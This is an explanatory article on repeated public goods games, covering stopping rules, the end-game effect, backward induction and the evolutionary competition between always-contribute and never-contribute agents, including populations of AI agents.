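# Random stopping and finite horizons in repeated public goods games, and what the end-game effect predicts for ALLC and ALLD populations of AI agents

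## The repeated public goods game and the ways it can end

The public goods game models a group in which each member decides whether to contribute their own resources to something that benefits everyone in the group. Economists run it as a laboratory experiment, usually for small sums of money, and biologists use it to study how cooperation evolves. Computer scientists now also run it with language models as players, partly because AI agents that work for different people can face the same choice. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes many AI assistants sharing one online service with a usage limit. Each assistant serves its own user best by using the service heavily, but if too many do so, everyone waits longer.

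In the repeated version, a group plays the same game round after round. People who know which round will be the last tend to stop contributing as it approaches, which economists call the end-game effect. If nobody knows when play will stop, the usual explanation for this effect no longer applies, so an unpredictable end seems like an easy way to protect cooperation. Whether it does so in a population of AI agents that either always or never contribute depends on the game, the stopping rule and how one kind of agent replaces another.

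### One round

Each of $n$ players starts the round with one token and either keeps it or contributes it to a pool. The pool grows by a factor $r$, and all $n$ players then receive equal shares of it, including those who put nothing in. If $k$ of them contribute, the payoffs are

$$\pi_C = \frac{rk}{n} \ \text{ for a contributor}, \qquad \pi_D = \frac{rk}{n} + 1 \ \text{ for a non-contributor.}$$

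A player who contributes a token gets back $r/n$, which economists call the marginal per-capita return (MPCR), and so loses $1 - r/n$ whatever the others do. The group as a whole receives $r$ for each token contributed. When $r$ is above 1 and $r/n$ is below 1, the game is a social dilemma, because each player earns more by keeping the token, but all of them earn less if everyone keeps it than if everyone contributes.

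Take four players and $r = 2$, so that the MPCR is 0.5. One player's earnings for the round are then:

| Other players who contribute | If this player contributes | If this player keeps the token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

Keeping the token earns a player 0.5 more in every row. If all four players keep their tokens, each ends up with 1 instead of the 2 they would get if all contributed.

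The 0.5 a player gains by switching from contributing to keeping is easy to confuse with the difference in earnings between keepers and contributors in the same group. If three players contribute and one keeps, the contributors earn 1.5 each and the keeper earns 2.5. All four get the same share of the pool, but only the keeper still has a token, so the difference is exactly 1 for any $r$ and any $n$. The gain from switching is $1 - r/n$, and this is what matters to a player deciding what to do. In a population where agents copy whoever earns more, strategies spread according to the difference in earnings.

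With $r$ fixed, the MPCR shrinks as the group grows. Willis and colleagues hold $r$ at 2 and test groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents. In the largest groups, an agent gets back less than a hundredth of each token it contributes.

Experimenters vary the details of the game. In a common laboratory design, four players each get twenty tokens per round, contribute as many as they like, and receive 0.4 for every token in the pool. Teo (2026) uses this design with language models in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), ten agents carry their earnings over from round to round, so early contributions raise the stakes later. Some theorists write the game with a cost of contributing instead of an initial token, which doesn't change who earns more.

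With only two players and an all-or-nothing choice, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would gain from cooperating but each is tempted not to. As Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) point out in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, it is the special case in which the gain from defecting on a cooperator equals the loss from cooperating with a defector. The two games are therefore related, so evidence from two-player experiments bears on the larger game, though a player in a big group cannot punish one free-rider without punishing everyone.

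### Players with and without conditions

A strategy for the repeated game is a rule that gives an action in each round, possibly depending on what has happened so far. ALLC always contributes, and ALLD never does. A conditional cooperator contributes only if enough of the others contributed before.

*Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (Choi and Huhh, 2021) groups all of these strategies into one family. A player with strategy $T_k$ contributes if at least $k$ of the other $n-1$ members contributed in the previous round. In a group of four, $T_0$ is ALLC, since the condition always holds, and $T_4$ is ALLD, since there are only three other members. $T_1$, $T_2$ and $T_3$ are increasingly strict conditional cooperators. All three contribute in the first round, but a $T_3$ player stops after one other member defects, while a $T_1$ player continues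 even if two do.

Conditional cooperators are the most common type among people. In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) pooled 17 replications of a standard test, with more than 7,000 individual observations, and found that free-riding was frequent and unconditional cooperation above the minimum was very rare. ALLC is therefore a poor description of most human players, although it is about the simplest strategy a piece of software can follow.

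A fixed strategy can still be conditional. Willis and colleagues have a language model write a strategy once and turn it into code. The code then runs unaltered, but it takes the history of play as input and can respond to it. A program that contributes until round eight and then stops is also fixed, but its behaviour depends on the round number. ALLC and ALLD are unconditional because they ignore both the history and the round number.

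### Stopping rules

The rules differ in when play stops and in what the players know about it.

| Rule | When play stops | What the players know |
|---|---|---|
| Known end | After round $T$ | $T$ |
| Fixed end unknown to the players | After round $T$ | Not $T$, though perhaps a minimum |
| Random stopping | After any round, with probability $1 - w$ | $w$ |
| Capped random stopping | As under random stopping, but never later than round $T_{max}$ | $w$ and $T_{max}$ |

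In the language-model experiments in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), three agents play ten rounds and are told this number in advance. Under random stopping, the game continues after each round with probability $w$, so its expected length is $1/(1-w)$ rounds, or five when $w = 0.8$. The expected number of remaining rounds is the same at the start of every round, so players who reach round 21 can still expect to play five rounds, including that one.

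A cap on the number of rounds changes that. With $w = 0.8$ and at most ten rounds, the expected length drops only a little, to about 4.5. But players who reach round nine can expect 1.8 more rounds, counting that one, and players who reach round ten know that it is the last. Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments*, note that the classic argument against cooperation requires only a commonly known upper bound, even if play will probably stop well before it. By that standard, many games with random endings are really capped. Reinhard Selten and two co-authors had objected in 1997 that laboratory subjects know the experimenter cannot go on forever.

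None of the four rules specifies whether the whole group stops at once or members leave one by one while the rest play on. Wardil and Amaral (2018), in *Cooperation in public goods games*, model individual exit for ALLC and ALLD players. Each member independently stays for the next round with probability $w$, and play ends when fewer than two remain or a maximum number of rounds is reached. At $w = 0.8$, a group of four stays complete for a second round with probability 0.8 under a group-wide stop, but only 0.41 under individual exit. Individual exit also changes the payoffs, since with $r = 2$ the MPCR rises from 0.5 with four players to 0.67 with three and 1 with two.

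### Real length and expected length

An experimenter can vary how long players expect a session to last without changing its actual length. Normann and Wallace (2004) came close to this in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, where pairs played a prisoner's dilemma. Some pairs knew that they would play 22 periods. Others were told only that there would be at least 22, and played 28. The rest were told that after period 22 a random draw would decide whether play continued, with a continuation probability of 1/6 or 5/6. Three of the four random sessions stopped right after period 22, so most of these players played exactly as many periods as the pairs who knew the length, but with different information about when the game would end. Normann and Wallace also note that an experimenter who simply withholds the length can't control what the players believe, and some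 may well guess.

In language-model experiments, the game the models play can accidentally differ from the one the researchers describe. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) re-examined their earlier work on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their first release described a random length with a known upper limit and scored the models against the prediction for a known last round. In the transcripts, every game had run for exactly 15 rounds, and the prompts showed the current round number but not how many rounds remained. They withdrew the benchmark because the models had been playing a game of unknown length. Sustained cooperation in round 15 doesn't contradict the theory if the player doesn't know that round 15 is the last.

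Players may also differ in whether they know how long the game will last. Bruttel and colleagues let each member of a pair choose whether to learn the length, which produced pairs in which only one player knew it.

Beliefs about when the game will end don't affect how ALLC and ALLD agents play, because ALLC always cooperates and ALLD always defects. The actual number of rounds still affects their total earnings.

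### End-game effect, unravelling and backward induction

Writers sometimes use these terms interchangeably. The end-game effect is the observed fall in contributions in the last round, or last few rounds, before a known end. It is distinct from the slow decline that usually starts in the early rounds of public goods experiments.

Unravelling is the spread of late defection to earlier and earlier rounds, and observing it requires the same population to play many games. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 94 people each played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. (The payoffs equal those of a two-player public goods game with $r = 4/3$, multiplied by six, minus three.) Cooperation dropped at the end of games throughout the experiment. The typical round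 of first defection moved earlier for about a week and then settled, so the end-game effect persisted without further unravelling. The final defection can also move later as players gain experience, as it did in experiments by Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015), where players could revise their choices almost continuously.

Backward induction is an argument that holds whether or not anyone plays the game. It starts from the last round, where defection has no later consequences, and works back to the first. Lindgren and Verendel (2013), in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, describe it as eliminating strategies step by step until only defection from the first round remains. Unravelling resembles this process but happens gradually, and it doesn't require anyone to reason this way. Players can learn from being exploited last time, and selection can also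 produce it. In the simulations reported in Nachbar's *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, cooperation eventually dies out, sometimes after partly flourishing for a long time.

*SODE* (2026), a study of social behaviour in language-model agents, conflates the terms when it attributes the late collapse of cooperation to backward induction and calls this the unravelling effect. Its measurement is clearer. For a game of $H$ rounds, it records the round in which an agent first defects, or $H+1$ if the agent never does, and tests whether this number falls over successive games. The number is always 1 for ALLD and $H+1$ for ALLC.

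### What a population adds

Evolutionary models drop the assumption that players reason about the game. Each agent has a type, such as ALLC or ALLD, and types that earn more become more common. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, give two readings of this. In biology, payoffs stand for reproductive success. In cultural evolution, individuals imitate others who are doing better, which takes far less thought than working out a best move. For a very large population both lead to the replicator equation,

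$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(\pi_i - \langle\pi\rangle),$$

where $x_i$ is the share of type $i$, $\pi_i$ its average payoff and $\langle\pi\rangle$ the average over everybody. A type grows while it earns more than the average.

In a finite population, chance affects which type spreads. A common model, the Moran process, repeatedly picks one agent to reproduce, favouring higher earners, and removes another at random to keep the population size at $N$. Eventually one type fills the whole population. A type's fixation probability is the chance that it does so starting from a single agent. This probability is $1/N$ when payoffs make no difference, so selection favours a type if its fixation probability is above $1/N$. Most such models also assume a well-mixed population, where groups form at random, so contributors do not benefit from being grouped preferentially with each other.

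Willis and colleagues apply the imitation reading to AI. Their simulated population has 512 users, each with an assistant built on a particular model and instructed to be either collective or selfish. A user compares earnings with a random peer and may copy that peer's model and instruction, so the population can change without any assistant revising its own behaviour. At their settings, the probability of copying is 50 per cent when the two earn the same and about 73 per cent when the peer is ahead by the largest possible margin.

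This can mislead anyone who looks only at averages. Suppose sessions last ten rounds and half the agents are ALLC, half ALLD. The mean round of first defection is 6, counted as in *SODE*, with agents that never defect assigned round 11. If ALLD spreads to four-fifths of the population, the mean falls to 3. This looks as if cooperation had unravelled, though each agent still does the same thing in every round. The example leaves open which of these ideas, if any, still apply to agents that never change their behaviour.

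## Why a known last round undermines cooperation and a random one need not

The usual explanation of the end-game effect assumes that players look ahead. Contributing lowers a player's earnings by $1 - r/n$ in every round. Someone who cares only about their own earnings accepts that loss only if it makes the others contribute later, so they have no reason to contribute in a round they know is the last.

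### Reasoning back from the last round

Suppose four players with $r = 2$ know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In round ten, each earns 0.5 more by keeping the token, whatever the others do, so all four keep it. In round nine, they foresee this and know that nothing they do will change round ten. Contributing would only lose each of them 0.5, so all four keep their tokens again. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to round one. Each player ends the session with 10 tokens, although full contribution would have given each 20.

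This argument has four premises:

- Every player knows which round is the last.
- This is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without limit.
- Each player cares only about their own earnings and takes any gain, however small.
- It is common knowledge that all the players are rational.

It also depends on the one-round game having only one Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which nobody gains by changing only their own action. If there were two, players could reward good behaviour in round nine by playing the better one in round ten.

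In round ten, the last round, self-interest is enough reason for a player to keep their tokens. In round nine, a player must also believe that the others will keep their tokens in round ten even if everyone contributes now. In round eight, a player must also believe that the others will hold this belief in round nine. By round one, the reasoning requires nine levels of belief, and common knowledge provides all of them.

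The strict conclusion is about subgame-perfect equilibria, in which each strategy remains a best reply after every possible history, including histories the strategies would never produce. Weaker notions of equilibrium don't allow cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma either. Abraham Neyman's discussion paper *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* starts from the result that all Nash equilibria of the finite game lead to defection in every round, as do all correlated equilibria, in which players can coordinate through outside signals.

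Game theorists disagree about whether rational players would reason this way. Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games of perfect information. The public goods game isn't one of these, because its players move simultaneously. Binmore had argued in 1987 that rational players need not stick to their backward-induction strategies once somebody has departed from the predicted path. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* entry illustrates the difficulty with a long run of mutual cooperation, after which each player must still expect the other to defect next, although the other has never done so. If an early contribution could make the others doubt this reasoning, contributing early might be rational.

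### A small doubt about the other player

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, dropped the assumption that rationality is common knowledge. In their main model, one player (COL) thinks there is a small probability $q$ that the other (ROW) can play only Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

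A rational ROW now has a reason to behave like a Tit for Tat player. If ROW departed from Tit for Tat even once, COL would know that ROW is rational, and by the ordinary argument both would then defect until the end. With many rounds left, ROW would lose more from this than it could gain from one defection. COL has a reason to cooperate too, since ROW answers every defection with a defection.

The number of rounds in which anyone defects therefore has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game. Set the payoff for mutual defection at 0 and for mutual cooperation at 1, and let $a$ be the payoff for defecting on a cooperator and $b$ the payoff of that cooperator. Leaving aside equilibria that another equilibrium would improve on for both players, nobody defects while more than

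$$1 + \frac{2a - 4b + 2q}{q}$$

rounds remain. A two-player public goods game with $r = 1.5$ has $a = 1.5$ and $b = -0.5$ on this scale. With a one-in-ten chance of Tit for Tat, defection can then occur only in the last 53 rounds, whether the session lasts 200 rounds or 2,000. The true figure may be far smaller. Kreps and colleagues mention a case in which their formula allows ten such rounds, although defection should occur only in the last one.

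The result depends on which type of player COL thinks ROW might be. If COL thought ROW might be ALLC, cooperation would still unravel, because an ALLC player contributes whatever COL does and a rational ROW defects at the end regardless. Suspecting that ROW plays Tit for Tat can sustain cooperation because Tit for Tat responds to what the partner did. Kreps and colleagues also consider players who might enjoy mutual cooperation. Long cooperation is then possible, but only if both players suspect this of each other, and constant defection remains an equilibrium.

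The doubt can even be about what the other player knows. If COL knows that ROW is rational but ROW isn't sure that COL knows this, ROW will still imitate Tit for Tat, and COL will play along because both benefit.

### Players who are almost selfish

Klumpp (2010), in *Finitely Repeated Voluntary Provision of a Public Good*, leaves out such doubts, partly because they are harder to model in a public goods game than in a prisoner's dilemma, and instead slightly relaxes the assumption of self-interest. Players can contribute any part of their endowment, and they value money but also get a little satisfaction from contributing when others do too. The one-round game then has two equilibria, one in which nobody contributes and one in which everybody contributes a small amount.

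The amount can be tiny. In Klumpp's 15-round example with four players and an MPCR of 0.5, it is less than three millionths of the endowment. But it gives players something to lose in the last round. The threat of losing it supports a slightly larger contribution in the round before, both together support a larger one in the round before that, and the amounts grow quickly. In this example, full contribution is possible until eight rounds before the end.

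Players who care only about money but ignore very small gains can achieve the same thing. Suppose four players in an all-or-nothing game with $r = 2$ won't change plans for an average gain of 0.05 tokens or less per remaining round, and any defection ends cooperation for good. Defecting then gains a player at most 0.5 tokens in total. That averages 0.05 per round with ten rounds left, so players keep contributing, but about 0.056 with nine left, so they stop.

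In both versions the decline depends on how many rounds remain, not on how many the group has already played. Klumpp also finds that larger groups can contribute for longer if the MPCR stays the same, because a defector loses the contributions of more people. If $r$ stays the same, smaller groups do better. Klumpp acknowledges that the predicted decline is too abrupt. In the model, contributions drop from full to almost nothing within a few rounds, whereas in experiments they usually start below full and decline more gradually.

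### When the end is not common knowledge

Players can all know that a game is finite without having common knowledge of when it ends. In *Finitely repeated prisoners’ dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012), one member of each pair receives the true number of rounds and the other receives a number five lower. A player who sees 10 knows that the game will last either 10 or 15 rounds. If it lasts 15, the partner has seen 15 and thinks that 20 rounds are possible, and a player who had seen 20 would think that 25 are possible. This sequence has no upper limit, so the players have no common final round from which to reason backwards. Mutual defection and mutual cooperation until the second-last round are both equilibrium outcomes.

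Neyman showed in *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999) that players can cooperate even if they are only slightly unsure of the number of rounds $T$. In his model, they always know $T$ to within a fixed margin, and with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ they know it exactly. When they do, they also know that the others know it, and so on for about $\varepsilon T$ layers. Backward induction needs roughly $T$ layers, so it no longer rules out cooperation.

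In a more everyday case, people know when they themselves will leave. *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi 2024) models two partners who each privately learn their own exit date, and the game ends for both when the first one leaves. Each player defects in their own last round. In the round before, a player still has a reason to cooperate, because the partner probably expects to stay longer and will cooperate in the next round if neither defects in this one. If the exit dates are independent, simple trigger strategies sustain cooperation under the same condition as when neither player knows anything about their exit date. If both players could see both dates, cooperation would unravel completely.

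Cooperation becomes harder when partners are likely to share an exit date. In a two-player public goods game with $r = 1.5$, the simple strategy fails once the probability of a shared date reaches one half. Salmi then constructs an equilibrium in which each player begins to defect at random as their own exit approaches. A partner who keeps cooperating during this phase is more likely to stay longer, which makes further cooperation worthwhile. For any probability of a shared date below 1, average payoffs approach those of full cooperation as the expected game gets longer. Salmi suspects that this would fail if the dates became increasingly synchronised over time. Managers who have to end a collaboration may therefore do less damage by telling each member privately than by announcing it to the whole team.

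Gallice and Monzón (2018), in *Cooperation in Social Dilemmas through Position Uncertainty*, study players who don't know their position in a sequence. Each of $n$ players decides once, in a random order, after seeing what up to $m$ of their immediate predecessors did. A player who sees $m$ predecessors can't tell how many came before those. Players contribute unless they see a defection, so a single defection makes everyone after it defect.

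With ten players and $r = 2.5$, someone who knew they were eighth, ninth or tenth would do better by defecting, and contribution would unravel from there. Someone who doesn't know expects to be somewhere around the middle, with enough successors to make contributing worthwhile. Gallice and Monzón prove that full contribution is an equilibrium if

$$r \geq 2\left(1 + \frac{m-1}{n-m+1}\right),$$

and that nobody contributes in equilibrium if $r$ is lower. Four players with $r = 2$ just meet this condition if they see one predecessor. If they see two, they need an $r$ of about 2.67, because a player with two visible predecessors is probably near the end. In a repeated game, players could be in a similar situation only if they had lost count of the rounds.

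### Cooperating up to a known end

It is also possible to keep the known end and change what players can do about it. Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, considers players who must use the same rule throughout. The rule is to contribute until somebody defects and then stop for good, and each player chooses a single probability of following it, which applies in every round. They can no longer contribute for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, since becoming less cooperative in round ten means becoming less cooperative from the start. Full contribution over $H$ rounds is then an equilibrium exactly when

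$$(H-1)(r-1) \geq 2\left(1 - \frac{r}{n}\right).$$

For four players with $r = 2$ and a random last round, an expected length of two rounds is enough to sustain cooperation. This applies to software that follows one rule in every round only if the rule punishes defection. If the other members were ALLC, a player would still gain by defecting in every round.

Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026), in *Refundable Deposits*, leave the players free to choose and add a neutral intermediary. After each round, everyone may pay in a deposit, which they get back at the end unless they were the first to deviate from the agreed play. In the four-player game, a player with more than 0.5 tokens at stake loses more than they gain by defecting in the last round. Salizzoni and colleagues prove that paying these voluntary deposits can be in each player's own interest if the game is long enough.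 The intermediary must see what everyone does and reliably follow the refund rule.

### How likely another round has to be

Under random stopping, players never reach a round that they know to be the last, so backward induction cannot start. This removes an argument against contributing, but a reason to contribute still has to come from how the other players respond.

The simplest response is grim trigger, a strategy in which a player contributes until someone defects and never contributes again after that. Suppose all $n$ players follow it and the session ends for the whole group at once. A player who defects gains $1 - r/n$ in that round but loses $r - 1$ in every later round, earning 1 instead of $r$.

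With continuation probability $w$, the expected number of later rounds is $w + w^2 + w^3 + \dots = w/(1-w)$. Contributing is therefore at least as good as defecting if

$$1 - \frac{r}{n} \leq \frac{w}{1-w}\,(r-1), \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad w \geq \frac{n-r}{r(n-1)}.$$

The threat is credible because nobody gains by contributing alone once the others have stopped. It is also the harshest punishment available, since a player who keeps the token earns at least 1 whatever the others do, so below the threshold no strategy can make full contribution an equilibrium.

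For four players with $r = 2$, the threshold continuation probability is one third. A defector gains 0.5 at once and loses 1 in each later round, so an average of half a later round is enough to cancel the gain. At this threshold, the average session lasts 1.5 rounds.

The effect of group size depends on what stays constant as the group grows:

| Players | Lowest $w$ if $r = 2$ | Lowest $w$ if the MPCR is 0.5 |
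|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 16 | 0.467 | 0.067 |
| 64 | 0.492 | 0.016 |
| 256 | 0.498 | 0.004 |

As the group grows, the threshold rises towards $1/r$ if $r$ is fixed and falls towards zero if the MPCR is fixed, although in the bottom row a fixed MPCR requires each contributed token to become 128 tokens. Both columns also assume that everyone notices a single defection and responds by no longer contributing, so one mistake in a group of 256 would end cooperation for good.

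This calculation depends on the continuation probability that players believe in. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had language models play 15 rounds without telling them the number, and point out that conditional cooperation can be equilibrium behaviour in such a game if players believe it is likely enough to continue.

### What random stopping leaves open

Constant defection by everyone is an equilibrium at every value of $w$. If the other three players never contribute, contributing lowers a player's payoff by 0.5 in each round and doesn't change what the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard result for the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, that there are also equilibria with any share of mutual cooperation between none and all. Random stopping with a high enough $w$ therefore makes cooperation possible, but it isn't enough to predict that players will cooperate.

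A higher $w$ makes cooperation less risky. Suppose a player in the four-person game thinks that the other three are either all grim-trigger players or all ALLD. At $w = 1/3$, following grim trigger is as good as always defecting only if the player is certain that the others follow it too. At $w = 0.5$, it is as good if the player thinks there is a one-half chance that they do. At $w = 0.8$, when sessions last five rounds on average, a one-eighth chance is enough, because grim trigger earns 3.5 more than always defecting if the others follow it and only 0.5 less if they are ALLD.

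The calculation assumes that opponents react to earlier play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if the other strategies ignore the history of play, the best reply is to defect unconditionally. In a group with three ALLC members, a forward-looking player earns 2.5 instead of 2 in each round by keeping the token, and no value of $w$ makes this unprofitable.

### Why a cap brings the argument back

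Suppose that the session continues with probability 0.9 after each round but never goes beyond round 20. On average it lasts about 8.8 rounds, and the chance of reaching round 20 is $0.9^{19}$, or about 13.5 per cent. If the players reach round 20, they know that it is the last round and they all defect. In round 19 they know this will happen, so they have no future cooperation to protect, and they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, as it does with a known end, however unlikely the players are to reach round 20.

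Round 19 shows why the small probability doesn't help. Nobody will contribute in round 20 anyway, so the others have no contributions to withdraw if a player defects in round 19. If they would otherwise contribute in round 20, the threat of withdrawal would be strong enough, because the defector's expected loss of 0.9 would exceed the immediate gain of 0.5.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this argument to Gregory Kavka in 1983 and gives the example of a shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second and won't live for a thousand years. The shopkeeper can have at most $10^{12}$ transactions with a given customer, and if this bound is common knowledge, both should apparently defect on the first sale. Becker and Cudd noticed that the argument works without a cap if players know all the continuation probabilities and these eventually become and remain very low. With four players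 and $r = 2$, defection is certain once the expected number of further rounds falls below one half for good.

The encyclopedia replies that these assumptions are much less plausible than they first appear. It is easy to know some generous upper bound, but if the shopkeeper and the customer knew every continuation probability from the start, they would also know the exact date after which no further transaction was possible. Each would also have to believe that the other had worked this out.

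A cap that players rarely reach also leaves them with very little to gain from planning to defect. If everyone follows grim trigger in the 20-round example, the best deviation is to wait and defect in round 20. At the start of the session, this plan is worth $0.135 \times 0.5$, or about 0.07 tokens, compared with expected earnings of about 17.6. With a known end, the same plan is worth the full 0.5. Players who ignore tiny gains when they make their plans could therefore cooperate under the cap, even though fully rational players could not. However, a player who reaches round 20 and reconsiders would gain the full 0.5 by defecting.

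The argument weakens further if the players don't know the cap. In round 20, they may think the cap is 20, 50 or 200, and as long as they consider another round likely enough, they still have something to lose by defecting. But if it is common knowledge that the cap can't be higher than 200, fully rational players can still reason backwards from round 200.

Players can escape the argument from the last round only if no upper limit on the game's length is common knowledge among them. Renault (1997), in *Privately Observed Time Horizons in Repeated Games*, studies two players who each know an upper limit but think the other may be overestimating how long the game will last. If they discount the future only slightly and enough rounds remain, they can sustain any outcome that gives both more than an equilibrium of the one-round game. This applies to capped sessions whose members have different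 information about the cap. If someone announces the cap to the whole group, it becomes common knowledge and the argument from the last round applies again.

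## Why a group-wide stop does not change who wins between ALLC and ALLD

The arguments about last rounds and continuation probabilities apply to players who can change what they do. ALLC and ALLD agents can't, so a stopping rule affects them only through the number of rounds they play. If the whole group stops at once, at a time that doesn't depend on its members' behaviour, both types play the same number of rounds on average. ALLD earns more per round, so it also earns more in total.

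### The gap per round and per session

Suppose a share $x$ of a large well-mixed population is ALLC. Every agent, whatever its own type, then has $(n-1)x$ contributors among its partners on average. An ALLC agent adds its own token to the pool and an ALLD agent keeps it, so their average earnings per round are

$$\pi_{ALLC} = \frac{r}{n}\big[(n-1)x + 1\big], \qquad \pi_{ALLD} = \frac{r}{n}(n-1)x + 1.$$

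The difference is $1 - r/n$ at every value of $x$. This is less than the difference of 1 between a keeper and a contributor in the same group, because each ALLC agent is itself a contributor, so ALLC agents are in groups with slightly more contributors on average.

If sessions last $E[L]$ rounds on average, and their length doesn't depend on what the agents do, ALLD's lead per session is

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{n}\right)E[L].$$

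Only the average length appears in this formula. It is always positive, so the stopping rule can make the gap larger or smaller but can't reverse it. With four players, $r = 2$ and half the population ALLC, the average totals are:

| Stopping rule | Expected rounds | ALLC | ALLD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds, known or unknown | 10 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 5 |
| Random stopping, $w = 0.9$ | 10 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 5 |
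| $w = 0.9$, at most 20 rounds | 8.8 | 11.0 | 15.4 | 4.4 |
| Random stopping, $w = 0.8$ | 5 | 6.25 | 8.75 | 2.5 |

Ending the game at a known tenth round gives the same result as continuing with probability 0.9 after each round. The cap in the third row would again let rational players reason backward from the last round, but for ALLC and ALLD agents it only makes sessions slightly shorter.

Putting the gap into the replicator equation gives

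$$\dot{x} = -x(1-x)\left(1-\frac{r}{n}\right)E[L],$$

so the ratio of ALLC to ALLD agents shrinks exponentially. If agents copy each other once per session, halving the expected length doubles the number of sessions ALLD needs to reach a given share. If sessions half as long also take place twice as often, even this delay disappears.

Chen, Zhou and Wang (2022), in *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games*, study a game in which players may also sit out a round for a fixed payoff. If the only strategies are ALLC, ALLD and ALLO (always sit out), the payoffs are the same as for contributing, keeping or sitting out in a game played once. The continuation probability doesn't affect these payoffs because they are averaged per round. Křivan and Cressman (2020), in *Defectors’ intolerance of others promotes cooperation in the repeated public goods game*, reach the same conclusion by analysing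 how groups form. If all groups expect to play the same number of rounds, the mix of groups is the same as in a single-round game, and the only stable outcome for $r < n$ is a population of defectors.

The result assumes that stopping is independent of behaviour, that groups keep their size, that selection acts on expected payoffs and that ALLC and ALLD are the only types. Groups that shrink as members leave can help ALLC, and the presence of conditional cooperators can make session length matter.

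Even adding another unconditional type, ALLO, can change ALLC's prospects. In Chen and colleagues' model, an ALLD agent takes over a population of ALLC almost every time. ALLO then readily invades the ALLD population, and a single ALLC agent takes over an ALLO population with a probability above $1/N$. The population therefore cycles through all three types, so ALLC keeps returning even though it still loses to ALLD whenever the two meet. At the settings of their main simulations, cooperation can't exceed 40 per cent, whatever the multiplication factor or the payoff for sitting out.

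### Small populations

In a finite population, an agent can't be its own partner. If $N_C$ of the $N$ agents are ALLC, an ALLC agent can meet $N_C - 1$ others of its type, while an ALLD agent can meet all $N_C$. Chen and colleagues give the expected payoffs of both types for this case. Subtracting one from the other shows that ALLC earns more than ALLD only if

$$\frac{r}{n} > \frac{N-1}{N-n}.$$

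The right-hand side is above 1 for any group of two or more, so the condition never holds in a social dilemma. With four players per group, $r$ would have to exceed 4.02 in a population of 512 and 7 in a population of eight. A smaller population increases ALLD's advantage. With $r = 2$, ALLD's lead per round is 0.503 tokens among 512 agents, 0.71 among eight, and 1 if the four players are the whole population, since everyone is then in the same group.

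Chance could still let ALLC take over. In Chen and colleagues' model of imitation, a parameter $s$ sets how strongly a peer's lead in expected payoff affects the chance that others copy it. Because ALLD's expected lead $G$ is the same at every mixture of the two types, their formula for the fixation probability of a single ALLC agent simplifies to

$$\rho = \frac{e^{sG}-1}{e^{NsG}-1}.$$

If agents compare session totals, $G$ is the lead per round multiplied by the expected number of rounds, so longer sessions have the same effect as stronger selection. With 100 agents, $s = 0.01$ and the usual four-player game, an ALLC agent would take over with probability 1 per cent if payoffs made no difference. The probability is 0.77 per cent with one-round sessions and 0.03 per cent with ten expected rounds, whether all sessions last exactly ten rounds or continue after each round with probability 0.9.

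### Luck in the length of sessions

These fixation probabilities assume that agents compare expected payoffs. If they compare what they actually earned, random stopping adds chance variation, because earnings depend on how long each session happens to last. At $w = 0.9$, one session in ten ends after the first round, and the standard deviation of session length is about 9.5 rounds.

In a population that is almost entirely ALLC, an ALLD agent earns 2.5 tokens a round and a typical ALLC agent earns 2. If every session lasts ten rounds, the ALLD agent ends with 25 tokens and the ALLC agent with 20, so ALLD is always ahead. With random stopping and separate sessions, the ALLD agent has more in only 56 per cent of comparisons and the ALLC agent in 43 per cent, and the rest are ties. The expected gap is 5 tokens in both cases. But if selection is so strong that agents always copy whoever earned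 more, random stopping slows the spread of ALLD considerably, and the first ALLD agents may well disappear through bad luck.

Luck in partners and session length still can't reverse ALLD's advantage. An ALLD agent earns $1 - r/n$ more per round than an ALLC agent with the same number of contributing partners and the same session length. Both types have the same chances of any given partners and session length, so ALLD is more likely to be copied under any rule that favours higher earners. ALLC's share is therefore expected to fall at every step. Its expected final share equals its fixation probability, which must then be below its starting share of $1/N$.

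Other kinds of random payoff can favour cooperation. Kroumi, Martin and Lessard show in *Evolution of cooperation with respect to fixation probabilities in multi-player games* that a contributor's fixation probability rises if the payoffs to defection vary together more strongly. Li and Lessard (2020) study a prisoner's dilemma in *Randomized matrix games in a finite population* where the payoffs to cooperation and defection fluctuate independently, and derive conditions on their variances under which selection favours cooperation. Random session length is different because it multiplies everyone's per-round earnings in a session by the same number of rounds, so an ALLC agent never gets ahead of an ALLD agent in its own group.

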